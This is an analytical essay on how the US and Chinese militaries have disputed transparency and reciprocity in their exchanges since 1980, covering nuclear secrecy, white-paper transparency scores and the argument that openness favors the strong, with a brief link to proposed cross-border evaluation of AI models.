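# Chinese attitudes to military transparency and reciprocity in US–China military exchanges, and what they suggest for AI

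## The two militaries and the contacts between them

The armed forces of the United States and China have exchanged visits, port calls, students and policy talks since 1980, with long interruptions. For most of that time the two governments have disagreed about how much each should show the other. Chinese officers have argued that openness helps the stronger military and exposes the weaker one. American officials have complained that Chinese visitors see more in the United States than American visitors see in China. The disagreement is about transparency, which is how much a military discloses about its forces and purposes, and reciprocity, which is what a host may expect in return for the access it gives.

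### Who runs each side

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), include a navy and an air force as well as an army, and they answer to the Communist Party. The party's Central Military Commission, chaired by party leader Xi Jinping, commands them. China also has a defense minister, but Kan's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014), a survey for the US Congress, explains that the minister has no operational command of forces and mostly handles foreign contacts. An American secretary of defense who meets the minister is therefore meeting a representative of the decision-makers. In 2014 the minister was one of the commission's eleven members, but by October 2026 purges had left only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, as ABC News reported in *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Zhang also helps to oversee discipline inside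 the military, which is unlikely to encourage other officers to be candid with foreigners.

China's military conducts its dealings with foreign militaries through a single office. Until 2016 this was the defense ministry's Foreign Affairs Office. A reorganization that year put it directly under the Central Military Commission and renamed it the Office of International Military Cooperation (Allen, Saunders and Chen 2017, *Chinese Military Diplomacy, 2003–2016*). Finkelstein (2010) reported in *The Military Dimensions of U.S. – China Security Cooperation* that the separate services had no apparent authority to arrange their own programs, and that even the commission might have to consult a party body on foreign affairs for some prominent exchanges.

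American authority is more scattered. The Office of the Secretary of Defense sets policy and holds the main talks, while the regional commands and the services have a good deal of freedom to plan contacts within it. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress, records who met whom in 2024. The official responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia hosted the deputy director of the Chinese cooperation office. The head of Indo-Pacific Command, which directs US forces across the region from Hawaii, spoke by video with the head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command, one of five regional commands. (The same report uses the department's newer name, the Department of War.)

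This looseness affects what visitors see. *U.S.-China Security Management* (2004), Pollpeter's RAND study for the US Air Force, found that American officers in the late 1990s ran a fuller program than some civilian officials had ordered or wanted. At least once, Chinese visitors got into a US submarine without authorization. Such a slip is harder to imagine on the Chinese side, where permission comes from the center.

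China's land-based missiles, nuclear and conventional, belong to a force that for decades had the uninformative name Second Artillery. Its commander gained a seat on the Central Military Commission only in 2004. At the end of 2015, as part of a military reorganization, China renamed it the Rocket Force and raised it from an independent branch to a full service. Its nearest American counterpart is US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for nuclear forces. American officials have tried to arrange visits between the two headquarters. The two commands match only roughly, because Strategic Command's nuclear forces include bombers and submarines, while many of the Rocket Force's missiles carry conventional warheads.

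### From partnership to intermittent contact

The relationship began as a partnership against the Soviet Union. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, shared intelligence on the Soviet military with Chinese officials. Formal military relations began in 1980, when Defense Secretary Harold Brown visited Beijing. In 1983 Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, proposed to build those relations on three "pillars": visits by leaders, exchanges between working-level officers, and cooperation on military technology.

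The PLA mainly wanted American technology. By 1987 the two governments had agreed on four sales: $22 million in help with making artillery ammunition, $8 million in torpedoes, $62 million in radars for locating enemy artillery, and a roughly $500 million program to modernize the electronics of Chinese F-8 fighters. China also bought 24 Sikorsky helicopters directly from the manufacturer. Finkelstein doubts that these sales improved the PLA's fighting ability much and thinks they mattered more as a sign of common cause.

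But they gave the Americans something to trade. US negotiators argued that they could not supply suitable equipment without knowing what the PLA needed it for. Chinese officials tried to confine the relationship to hardware but, by RAND's account, understood that they would have to accept the other two pillars to get the hardware. This is the clearest case in the history of these contacts where the United States obtained some Chinese openness in exchange for goods that China wanted.

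The trade ended in June 1989, when the PLA killed demonstrators in Beijing and the United States suspended both military contacts and arms sales. Congress wrote the arms ban into law the following February. The Clinton administration resumed contacts in the autumn of 1993, but the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, removing the reason for the partnership. The United States now offered visits and talks but no weapons, and Kan judges that the relationship never regained the closeness of the 1980s.

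Since then, contacts have risen and fallen with political relations between the two countries. They decreased after China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, increased after presidential summits in 1997 and 1998, and broke off after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A collision between a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance plane in 2001 set them back again. Finkelstein counted at least six occasions between 1989 and 2010 when one side or both suspended or sharply cut military relations. Chinese warships joined an American-led exercise in 2014. Some regular talks later lapsed and did not resume until 2024. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon promised a wider range of communication with the PLA, emphasizing nuclear stability and keeping encounters from escalating.

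Finkelstein reserves the term "security cooperation" for two militaries working together toward a common objective. By that definition, the US and Chinese militaries cooperated somewhat in the 1980s and very little afterward. Most of their later dealings were contact rather than cooperation, and the argument over transparency is largely about the purpose of that contact.

### What each kind of contact can reveal

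The Pentagon's plan for 1999, made near the high point of the relationship, called for about 80 activities, including 12 visits by senior officials and 40 "functional" exchanges (visits to facilities, student exchanges and professional discussions between mid-level officers). The program for 2000, after the Belgrade bombing, had 34 activities.

Visits and meetings between leaders dominate the public record. Allen and colleagues found that senior-level meetings made up 83 percent of the PLA's diplomatic activity with all countries from 2003 to 2016. Their count leaves out functional exchanges, policy dialogues and officer education, for which the data were too patchy, so the true share was certainly lower. Leaders' meetings can show what a government wants and what it objects to, but they show little about its forces. Many consist of scripted talking points, and most of the PLA officers involved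 have no power to negotiate or to give their real views. Finkelstein observed that senior Chinese visitors to the United States cared about *whom* they would see, while Americans going to Beijing cared about *what* they would see.

Americans have therefore put more weight on visits to bases, ships, schools and depots. Visits can reveal aspects of competence that satellite images and weapons inventories do not, such as who makes the decisions in a tank crew. Chinese officers, for example, came away impressed that American sergeants and petty officers often did jobs that the PLA gave to commissioned officers. Visitors can also judge the state of the equipment and the standard of training, provided that the unit is typical.

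That proviso is the difficulty with a *host-controlled visit*, in which the host alone chooses the site, the route, the speakers and what they say. Most unit visits in this history were of that kind, in both countries. When a PLA delegation went to Fort Hood in Texas, it flew over a mile-long formation of M1A1 tanks, which is not how an army normally parks them. In January 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen toured what his hosts described as the air force command center for the Beijing region, and he called the tour an important, if symbolic, step toward sharing information. According to RAND, many people suspect that the center was a fake. The study gives no evidence for this suspicion, which may be wrong, but a guest who cannot choose the site has no good way to check.

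China has granted some American requests for greater access and refused others. In 2014 it agreed to let Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel tour its first aircraft carrier, the *Liaoning*. The Hudson Institute's *Hagel's Visit Highlights Greater Chinese Military Transparency* described this as part of a welcome trend. China had earlier refused to let the US Air Force's chief of staff fly one of its Su-27 fighters, partly because of contractual obligations to Russia, which had supplied them.

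Exercises can reveal more than tours because they show tactics and procedures in use. In 2014, China sent a destroyer, a frigate, an oiler and a hospital ship to RIMPAC, a multinational naval exercise held around Hawaii. The US Navy invited them to drills that included gunnery, counter-piracy, disaster relief, and search and rescue. It turned down a Chinese request for training in landing forces by helicopter on a ship whose crew resists. China also stationed an intelligence-collection ship just outside Hawaii's territorial waters, presumably to gather information on some of the activities its other ships had not been invited to join.

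Port calls are at the other end of the scale. The US Navy visited Qingdao in 1986, and the two navies have occasionally called at each other's ports since. A port call lets the hosts look over a ship and meet its crew, but Finkelstein classes port calls as mainly symbolic. Both governments have valued them largely as something to grant or refuse.

Officer education works more slowly. In the 1980s Chinese soldiers trained at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, on the artillery radars their government had bought. Today's exchanges are closer to academic visits, such as the one officials from China's National Defense University made to the US National Defense University in June 2024. Officers can learn from them how another military thinks and what it means by its words. Kan notes that when President Obama spoke of a "positive" relationship with China, the official Chinese translation used a word meaning "proactive".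 Also in June 2024, the two defense establishments held the first meeting of a working group on terms and translations.

Policy talks bring officials together on a schedule that doesn't depend on leaders' visits. The Defense Consultative Talks began in December 1997 and had reached their fifteenth round by 2014. Such talks can clarify doctrine and policy, and a refusal to talk can also be informative. A year after the two presidents agreed in 2006 to discuss nuclear arms, a senior Pentagon official told Congress that the PLA had not responded.

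Some of these talks produce a *confidence-building measure*, a step short of arms limitation that is meant to reduce fear, surprise or accidents between rivals. Examples include the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, and the defense hotline that China accepted in 2007. Such a measure may involve disclosure, as when one side shows the other a base, but it does not have to. For example, two navies can agree on how their ships should pass each other without disclosing how many missiles the ships carry.

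The mix of contacts has shifted toward talks. In 2004 RAND recommended relying more on high-level dialogue and cutting back facility visits and other functional exchanges, which disputes over reciprocity had long complicated. The 2024 program looks much like what RAND recommended. The Pentagon's account of that year lists mostly calls, meetings and working groups on crisis communication and safe operations, and no visits by either side to the other's combat units. The evidence on what such visits reveal therefore comes mostly from the 1990s and 2000s, when the PLA was much weaker.

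### Why the record matters for AI

People now consult this history because of two proposals about artificial intelligence. Under one, China would host foreign evaluators, who would test a Chinese AI model on the premises and terms of its developer or the government. Under the other, Chinese experts would visit the American laboratories that build the most advanced models. In either case, guests would be judging a rival's capabilities from what the host chose to show, at a time when the two governments have only begun to discuss AI. The Pentagon's plan for military exchanges in 1999 also included a laboratory visit, a Chinese trip to Sandia National Laboratory, which does engineering work on American nuclear weapons. The plan leaked to the *Washington Times* in February of that year, and members of Congress objected to the exchanges. In October a new law restricted what the PLA could be shown,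 including the Defense Department's own laboratories.

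## What each side means by military transparency

American and Chinese officials both say they favor military transparency, but they use the term for different things. *Transparency of capabilities* means disclosing the numbers, types, locations, performance and cost of a military's forces. *Transparency of intentions* means disclosing what those forces are for, including doctrine, policy and any limits a government says it will observe on the use of force. American officials mostly ask for transparency of capabilities, while Chinese officials mostly respond by describing their intentions and object when Americans call them secretive.

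### The American usage: a check on stated goals

Kiselycznyk and Saunders (2010), in *Assessing Chinese Military Transparency*, a study from the Pentagon's National Defense University, noted that people who write about transparency rarely define it. By their own definition, which fits most American complaints, a military is transparent if it provides enough information about its capabilities and policies for other countries to judge whether those capabilities match its own country's stated security goals. This requires much less than full disclosure. If a government says it only wants to defend its coast, outsiders need to know roughly how many landing ships it is building, but not the ships' radio frequencies.

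The definition also suggests that Americans want to know about capabilities largely as evidence of intentions. In Singapore in June 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that no nation threatened China and asked why it was buying and deploying so many weapons. He was asking about China's purpose, but a statement of peaceful intentions would hardly have answered him, because the purchases were the reason for doubting such statements.

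Kenneth Allen quoted Rumsfeld's question in *The PLA's Path Toward Transparency*, a survey of what the PLA then published, written for RUSI, a London defense institute. The PLA published a lot, including a daily newspaper, works on strategy and campaigns, and hundreds of laws and regulations. But it released almost nothing about its weapons or the breakdown of its personnel, and it used five-digit cover numbers to hide the identity of every unit of regiment size or larger. It even kept some foreign officers away from its Russian-designed Sukhoi fighters, even though they could see these fighters in other countries and read about them in standard reference books.

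### The Chinese usage: intentions first

Luo (2007), in *China to increase military transparency*, gave one of the fullest Chinese accounts. Luo Yuan, then a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, wrote that transparency is "relative and not absolute". Every country keeps military secrets, Luo argued, and every country tells its allies more than its rivals. Disclosure should therefore be voluntary and gradual, both sides should disclose at the same time, and the biggest military powers should go first. (Luo also held that ambiguity protects poorer countries.)

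Luo ranked intentions above capabilities, based on the common formula "intention plus capability equals threat". In Luo's view, a country with no hostile intentions is no threat, whatever its capabilities, so governments should begin by declaring their strategies and making pledges, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese leaders had promised for generations never to seek hegemony, and Luo asked what strategic intent could be more transparent than that.

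The formula doesn't really support the ranking. Luo accepts that intention without capability is no threat either, so proof of modest capabilities should reassure others just as well. It might reassure them more, because a government can drop a pledge much faster than it can build a missile force.

Not all Chinese officers talk about transparency as Luo does. Zhou (2015), in *Paper shows transparency of military*, described China's recent defense white papers, its official statements of military policy, as open about both "capabilities and intentions". Still, Chinese officials have fairly consistently ranked openness about intentions first. Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, quotes a 2009 Chinese statement that openness about strategic intentions is the "most basic and important" kind.

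The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American arms control group, encountered this difference when it brought Chinese and Western specialists together to discuss transparency. One participant felt the two groups were "talking past each other". The Western participants wanted modest technical measures aimed at specific problems, while the Chinese participants wanted to talk first about Taiwan, American forces in East Asia and an American nuclear posture that treated China as an adversary.

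*Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2003) attributed the disagreement over transparency to different moral assumptions. Most Westerners regard openness as good in itself, because they expect to keep public institutions honest by examining them. Many Chinese do not share that view and see no general duty to disclose. They also tend to trust personal commitments more than written rules, so they take a declaration of intent more seriously than an American official would. Many Western analysts dismiss China's no-first-use pledge as propaganda, but the Chinese participants seemed to mean it.

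This is a broad generalization from one project, as the group partly conceded, and its own essay contains a simpler explanation, which is China's interests. From the late 1970s China began to publish economic data it had guarded, because it needed foreign capital and markets, and its leaders then found disclosure could be useful. If interests changed what China disclosed about its economy, they could also change what it discloses about its military. In another article, Zhou calls transparency a Western conception and secrecy part of Chinese culture, but adds that culture can change. He expects China to become more open as it grows more confident of its own strength and of other countries' good intentions.

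Americans usually hope that disclosure will produce trust, whereas Zhou and Luo want some trust before disclosure. Luo argues that without trust, nobody will believe what is disclosed.

Two Chinese scholars in the project, Zhu Mingquan and Bo Yan, responded to the objection that a state can easily make pledges it doesn't mean. They argued that a state may reasonably hide its weapons, but that lying about its intentions ruins its reputation and so damages its own interests. This is a fair reason to give some weight to a policy that a government has repeated for decades. It is less help in predicting what that government would do in a war over Taiwan, when it might care more about other things than its reputation.

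The Union of Concerned Scientists suggested a way to test declarations without counting weapons. Outsiders with access to another country's officers, academies and policy meetings can judge whether the people who would carry out a policy appear to believe in it.

### Chinese complaints about American secrecy

Chinese writers also accuse the United States of secrecy. Teng (2012), in *Strategic Transparency*, pointed out that the United States developed its F-117 stealth fighter in deep secrecy before using it in Panama in 1989 and in the Gulf War, and that few people know exactly what it spends on nuclear weapons research. Luo cited the Pentagon's rules against giving away secrets during foreign exchanges. Luo also complained that some critics would call China opaque until it supplied information that confirmed their idea of a Chinese threat.

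These examples show that the United States keeps secrets, but not that it keeps as many as China. The complaint is stronger when it concerns intentions. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Chinese specialists thought their government had been very clear about its defensive nuclear arsenal and its claim to Taiwan. They saw American intentions as either hostile or hard to read, and American war planners would not rule out a nuclear first strike. The specialists therefore claimed that China was more transparent than the United States.

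### The nuclear case

The two sides' meanings differ most on nuclear weapons. In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the country's unconditional no-first-use policy "the most practical measure of transparency". The ministry also says that China will not use nuclear weapons against countries without them and keeps its nuclear force at a "moderate" level of alert in normal times, but it does not give the number of warheads.

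In March 2026 China took disarmament diplomats and other representatives from nearly 20 countries to see a decommissioned nuclear facility in Chongqing, which it had stopped building when it was 85 percent complete. China presented the unfinished plant as proof of its restraint. The plant is some evidence of China's past intentions, but it provides no information about the current arsenal.

An exchange in June 2026 followed the usual pattern. A questioner asked the defense ministry about American and Japanese claims of a "massive and non-transparent" Chinese buildup. The spokesperson, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, replied that China followed a policy of no first use and kept its forces at the minimum level its security required, according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026).

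China has not disclosed the size of its nuclear arsenal, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, based on satellite images, official statements and conversations with officials. The paper notes that most other nuclear-armed states have not disclosed the size of their arsenals either. China used to report its stock of separated plutonium, a warhead material, to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but has not done so since 2017.

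Such estimates can go badly wrong. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 460 warheads by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s. That gap supports Chinese officials who accuse the Pentagon of exaggerating, though their government's secrecy made the exaggeration easier. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's current figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos, whose existence China has barely acknowledged.

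Without numbers, nobody outside China can check its claim to keep a minimum force. Chen said that China has *always* kept to the minimum, which would mean, if the estimates are right, that the minimum rose from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 620 today. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Chinese white paper repeated the minimum-force claim in November 2025, while US intelligence was alleging that China had put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases.

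But knowing how many warheads China has wouldn't tell outsiders why it is building them. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, and many people in Washington see this as an attempt to catch up quickly with the United States. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, finds a different explanation in Chinese sources: since the 1960s, China's leaders have sized the force according to who they thought their main adversary was. Either explanation is consistent with 1,000 warheads, so to choose between them, outsiders would need to know what China's leaders think a sufficient force is and what would change their minds. Kiselycznyk and Saunders made a similar suggestion in 2010, that China could give future force levels in round numbers or just describe the conditions that would affect them.

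China says it refuses because disclosure would weaken a small arsenal. Teng wrote that publishing the details of a minimal deterrent would "undoubtedly invalidate" it. At the NPT Review Conference in May 2026, the Chinese delegation added that nuclear states differ too much in their forces and circumstances for a "one size fits all" rule (*Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I*, 2026).

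Other nuclear powers have made that position easier to defend. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing its warhead numbers, and the New START treaty, which had produced official data on American and Russian deployments, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Kristensen and Korda (2026) conclude in *World nuclear forces* that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less transparent.

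### Attempts to measure openness

Kiselycznyk and Saunders scored defense white papers on transparency to try to replace the exchange of accusations. They adapted a template by Choi Kang, a South Korean defense analyst, into 19 categories under seven headings. Each paper got one of four ratings in each category: the lowest if it had no relevant information, the second if it only listed things, the third if it described them, and the highest if it also analyzed them. Two raters scored each paper separately and resolved disagreements by rechecking the written criteria. The study covered China's six white papers from 1998 to 2008 and 13 recent ones from elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region.

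| Heading | Rating of China's 2008 white paper |
|---|---|
| Security environment | Mostly medium |
| National security goals | Medium |
| General defense policy | High for doctrine, medium for missions |
| Major areas of concern | Low to medium |
| Current defense posture | Mostly low, with nothing on total personnel |
| Budget and procurement | One of the least transparent areas |
| Exchanges and peacekeeping | Among the best examples in the region |

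The ratings were generally higher for intentions than for capabilities, because China explained its doctrine well and its forces badly. The 2008 paper named no specific weapons system and was the first in the series to omit the PLA's total size. Kiselycznyk and Saunders found a "gradual but modest" rise in transparency over the decade, with some reversals. For instance, the 2002 paper described the air force's structure in detail that later papers neither repeated nor withdrew, so readers could not tell whether the description was still accurate.

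China's 2008 paper was about as open as those of India and most Southeast Asian countries, and much less open than those of Japan and South Korea. Part of the dispute is over which comparison matters. Kiselycznyk and Saunders preferred to compare China with the larger countries, given its growing power. A Chinese officer who saw China as a developing country could have cited the same scores in its defense.

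The method has limits, which the two researchers mostly acknowledged. They did not check whether the white papers were accurate, and they ignored everything a government published elsewhere. Australia, which puts its budgets and equipment plans in separate documents, therefore scored lower than they thought it deserved. They did not score the United States because it publishes no single white paper, so their results can't show how it compares with China. The results also cover only the first six of the ten defense white papers that China issued up to 2019.

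China also reports to the United Nations, and these reports do contain figures. In 2007 it joined the UN system for reporting military spending and went back to the UN register of conventional arms, in which countries list their imports and exports of seven types of weapon. It had left the register after 1996, when, in Luo's words, "a particular country" (evidently the United States) began listing its arms sales to Taiwan, and it returned once that country stopped. China had objected to the treatment of Taiwan as a buyer in its own right, and its objection had little to do with keeping its own arms trade secret.

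The UN's standard spending form, which many countries fill in, led China to add some detail to its own white papers. Kiselycznyk and Saunders found that the 2008 white paper's new breakdown of spending between active and reserve forces came straight from China's submission to the UN that September. The arms register covers less than it may seem to, because a list of imports and exports omits the weapons that a country builds for itself.

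### The anti-satellite test of 2007

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a ground-launched missile, without giving notice. The test fits neither definition well. It showed a capability more convincingly than a white paper could, because other countries could observe the result. But China had disclosed nothing in the ordinary sense, and by 2010, as Kiselycznyk and Saunders noted, it still had not explained in any detail why it conducted the test or what other anti-satellite weapons it was developing.

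By the American definition, the test had shown outsiders a capability, but they knew too little about China's policy to check the capability against it. In February 2008 China and Russia formally proposed a treaty to ban placing weapons in space and using force against objects there. The test may have been consistent with that aim, for example as a way to press the United States to negotiate, or it may have been preparation for attacking American satellites in a war. By Luo's definition, China should have stated its intent first. Instead it revealed the weapon and withheld its purpose, the kind of information it claims to give most freely.

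## The argument that transparency serves the stronger side

China says that publishing its warhead numbers would weaken a small arsenal. This is one case of a broader argument, which Chinese officers and scholars have also applied to conventional forces:

1. A strong military that discloses its capabilities deters its rivals.
2. A weak military that discloses its capabilities shows its rivals where to strike, or how hard they can press it with threats and demands.
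3. A uniform standard of disclosure therefore favors the strong.
4. The weaker side may therefore refuse that standard.

### Who has made the argument

Teng Jianqun, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, went through all four steps in a few sentences in Beijing Review in 2012. Teng wrote that openness about capabilities has "an effect of strategic deterrence" for strong countries, but makes weaker countries "even more vulnerable" by exposing their limited resources. Teng concluded that nobody should judge the two by the same standard, and that weak countries have reason to be wary when powerful ones demand openness.

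Lu Yin, a researcher at the PLA's National Defense University, had made the first point more bluntly in 2009, in a statement that Kardon quotes. Lu said that "transparency is in favor of the strong, as deterrence", and that strong countries use it to pressure or even bully weak ones. *Military Transparency involving China and the United States* (Lu 2012) added that a weaker country can also deter its rivals by staying vague. This goes further than Teng's claim, because it treats secrecy as a way to deter an opponent as well as to hide from one.

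PLA strategists have recommended disclosure when it suits China. *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese text, lists large parades, joint exercises and military visits as ways to show an enemy one's strength. It also allows China to publish information about its strategy and forces, if conditions permit and no secrets leak. By this reasoning, a host may invite foreign officers to a base to deter them.

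Chinese diplomats have made the same argument more politely. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear scholar, traces the official position in a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*. In 1993 Peng Qingyuan, a member of China's legislature, presented an early version to a conference of parliamentarians in New Delhi. It included the demand that the biggest powers disclose first. Peng's basic principle was "undiminished security for all countries", and the report China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in April 2026 still uses nearly the same phrase.

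The argument's fourth step doesn't follow from its third without a principle like this. Most rules favor somebody, and that alone doesn't entitle the others to ignore them. But if no state should have to become less safe for the sake of openness, then a weak state may refuse a disclosure that would endanger it. The principle doesn't justify refusing harmless disclosures. It also applies to China's neighbors, who could reply that Chinese secrecy makes them less safe.

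### Mastro's survey of Chinese sources

A few quotations can't show how common this reasoning is. Oriana Skylar Mastro, an American political scientist, looked for it more systematically in *The Vulnerability of Rising Powers*, an article in the journal *Asian Security*. She began with a puzzle. Secrecy should in theory make conflict more likely, so why would a rising power choose it? Her answer, the "vulnerability hypothesis", is an explanation of why rising powers are likely to reject military transparency, and of when that might change. She examined more than 100 Chinese sources and found four strands of thinking consistent with it:

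- The United States is inherently dangerous because it is a declining hegemon.
- Transparency increases the risk of war while power is shifting from one state to another.
- Transparency gives the opponent operational advantages.
- Only the strong can use transparency to strengthen deterrence.

The last two strands are Teng's premises. The other two supply a motive and a reason for urgency. A weakness is dangerous only if another state wants to exploit it, and these writers expect a declining leading power to want to. The Strategist's *PLA tries its hand at transparency*, a 2014 Australian commentary, warned that a rising power may provoke a stronger state that fears for its future security if it reveals that it is weak but improving.

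This worry applies even more to future plans than to present forces. A government might not mind its rivals knowing how weak it is today, but not want them to know how strong it expects to be in ten years. What China publishes about its nuclear weapons fits this pattern. Wu found that China says most about its intentions, less about the program's history, still less about its current forces, and almost nothing about future development. If China withholds its plans because it fears early interference, growing stronger would not necessarily lead it to disclose them soon.

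The abstract of Mastro's survey calls her sources "authoritative" but doesn't say what qualified them or how she searched for them. Chinese publishers produce so much on military affairs that a determined reader could probably find 100 sources for each of several positions. So although the survey is good evidence that the argument is widespread and has these four parts, it is weaker evidence that most Chinese strategists accept all of them.

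It is harder still to show that the argument *causes* the secrecy. Officers and scholars who write about a policy often have to defend it, and protecting the weak is a respectable defense. The Diplomat's 2014 article *Why Isn't China's Military More Transparent?* suggested less respectable motives, such as hiding large-scale corruption among officers or a doctrine that relies on surprise attack. The most likely explanation, according to the article, was that Chinese forces were less capable than they appeared, which is close to Mastro's explanation. An officer who wanted secrecy to hide corruption would hardly say so in a military journal, so a survey of such writing would miss that motive.

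A better test is to look at what China hides. If vulnerability explains China's secrecy, it should mostly hide things that would help an enemy. The PLA refused to let some foreign officers near Sukhoi fighters that they could inspect in other countries, which doesn't fit this very well. It may have wanted to hide the condition of its aircraft or the skill of its pilots, but it may also have refused out of habit.

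### How secrecy protects a small nuclear force

The premise that disclosure endangers the weak is most convincing for a small nuclear force. A state deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate, so some of its weapons must be able to survive the attack. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) lists four ways to make retaliation practically certain. A state can build so many weapons that some are bound to survive, keep at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea, keep missiles in silos ready to launch on warning of an attack, or keep mobile missiles moving at random.

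Wu argued that China relied instead on *first-strike uncertainty*, the chance that an attacker would suffer retaliation even after trying to destroy China's whole force. This uncertainty arises mainly because the attacker may not know how many weapons China has or where they are.

A state may hide where its missiles are because an attacker can target the ones it finds. It may also hide how many it has, because without the total an attacker can't tell whether it has missed any. If the state publishes the total, the attacker can check its list against that number. Hiding the total matters much less for a large force, because an attacker facing thousands of weapons already knows that it won't destroy them all.

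According to the Carnegie Endowment volume, Chinese scholars have told American counterparts that the United States could disclose its exact number of warheads without weakening deterrence, while China would make its own force less likely to survive by doing the same. In May 2010 the United States disclosed that it had 5,113 warheads as of September 2009. Teng (2010), in *Transparency Conceals Fear*, responded that states with few nuclear weapons customarily stay ambiguous to keep those weapons effective. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, likewise said in a 2020 interview that it was important to keep a "certain degree of ambiguity" about numbers because China's force was "extremely limited".

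Concealment also makes an attacker less sure of its intelligence. Wu cites the 1991 Gulf War, when American and allied forces made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, with no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. A nuclear first strike would have to do far better, since even one surviving missile could destroy a city. Denis Healey, a former British defense secretary, thought a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union.

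The United States and the Soviet Union did the opposite of what Wu describes. Under their arms control treaties, they exchanged the numbers and coordinates of their strategic weapons and diagrams of the sites, and promised not to hide the weapons from each other's satellites. Both forces were large enough to survive such disclosure, but for a small force the data might serve as a target list. An American who cites these treaties as a model for China therefore has to explain why the same disclosure would be safe for the smaller side.

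Wu thought that some American scholars wrongly assumed perfect intelligence when they argued that the United States could destroy China's entire force. But Wu also thought that Avery Goldstein, another American scholar, was too optimistic in arguing that China's uncertain ability to retaliate was enough to deter an attack. China's mobile missiles traveled with support trucks, six for the DF-21, which made them easier to find, and they could fire only from sites surveyed in advance. In Wu's account, rivals came to believe that China could retaliate once its missiles could reach them and had some ability to move and hide. Secrecy made those missiles a stronger deterrent but could not have deterred rivals without them.

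This case for secrecy is strong only for the locations of nuclear weapons and, while the force is small, their total number. It does little to justify hiding the defense budget or the number of landing ships. It also weakens as the force grows. Even an attacker that knew the total would find China's present force, estimated at about 600 warheads, much harder to destroy than the much smaller force of 2020.

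China could reply that missile defenses have raised the number of warheads it needs. If a first strike destroyed most of its missiles, American defenses would only have to stop the rest. The ministry's 2026 report objects strongly to "Golden Dome", the missile-defense program that the United States launched in 2025. The number of warheads China needs before it can safely publish its total therefore depends partly on how well American defenses work, which nobody knows with much confidence.

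Secrecy also protects only what the other side hasn't found. Wu noted that China's silos were invisible on Google Earth, but that American reconnaissance satellites might still have located them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Liu Gongliang, a physicist who advised China's negotiators on the nuclear test ban, thought that governments accept disclosure once its benefits outweigh the burden of keeping secrets that new technology has made easier to uncover. American planners could still use an official total to check whether their own count was complete, but China loses less by confirming a count that is already good.

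### Whether a hidden force can deter

One objection to Lu's claim that vagueness deters is that adversaries need to know something about a state's forces to be deterred by them, as Oliker, Staerk and colleagues point out in a working paper on arms control. China says it is modernizing its military for deterrence, so it would seem to have a good reason to show what it has.

The objection is right that a completely hidden force can't deter anyone. But China's rivals know it has nuclear missiles and don't know whether they could destroy them all. That doubt can deter them because even one surviving missile would do so much damage. This reply is less convincing for conventional weapons. An admiral who isn't sure whether China has 50 or 80 missiles of some type can plan for the likely losses and may decide to accept them.

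In *Opaqueness at Heart of Chinese Military's U.S. Strategy*, Lee argues that the PLA is trying to deter the United States through conventional secrecy. By avoiding contact with the US military, it hides the shortcomings of forces that have not fought a war since 1979. It also tries to prevent Washington from estimating how much it would lose by intervening in a war over Taiwan. Lee calls this "walking a fine line" because China must convince American leaders that their losses would be unacceptable while preventing them from estimating those losses. A president who can't estimate them might stay out of the war, but might also enter it expecting to win easily.

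### When silence gives weakness away

Teng illustrated the value of secrecy with a story from *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a classic Chinese novel. Zhuge Liang, facing a much stronger enemy, made the enemy believe that an empty fortress was full of traps and ambushes. The trick would fail if the enemy expected any commander with a full garrison to display it, because the enemy would then conclude that a fortress showing no soldiers was empty.

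A made-up example shows how much secrecy depends on what strong states do. Suppose there are 100 states, 50 weak and 50 strong, and a rival can't tell which are which. The rival presses a state only if it thinks the state is at least 60 percent likely to be weak. Any state that discloses its forces does so truthfully.

If every state stays silent, the rival thinks each one has a 50 percent chance of being weak and presses none of them. If a rule makes every state disclose its strength, the rival presses the 50 weak states and leaves the strong ones alone. So far, this simplified case supports the Chinese argument that transparency serves the stronger side.

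Now suppose there is no such rule, but strong states can disclose voluntarily to gain deterrence, as the argument's first premise says. If all 50 do, only weak states are still silent, and the rival presses every one of them. But 17 disclosures are enough to make the rival press every silent state. After 16, 50 of the 84 silent states are weak, or 59.5 percent, so the rival holds back. After 17, the share is 50 out of 83, just over 60 percent, and it presses them all.

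So the first two premises partly conflict. When strong states gain more by showing their strength, silence looks more suspicious and protects weak states less.

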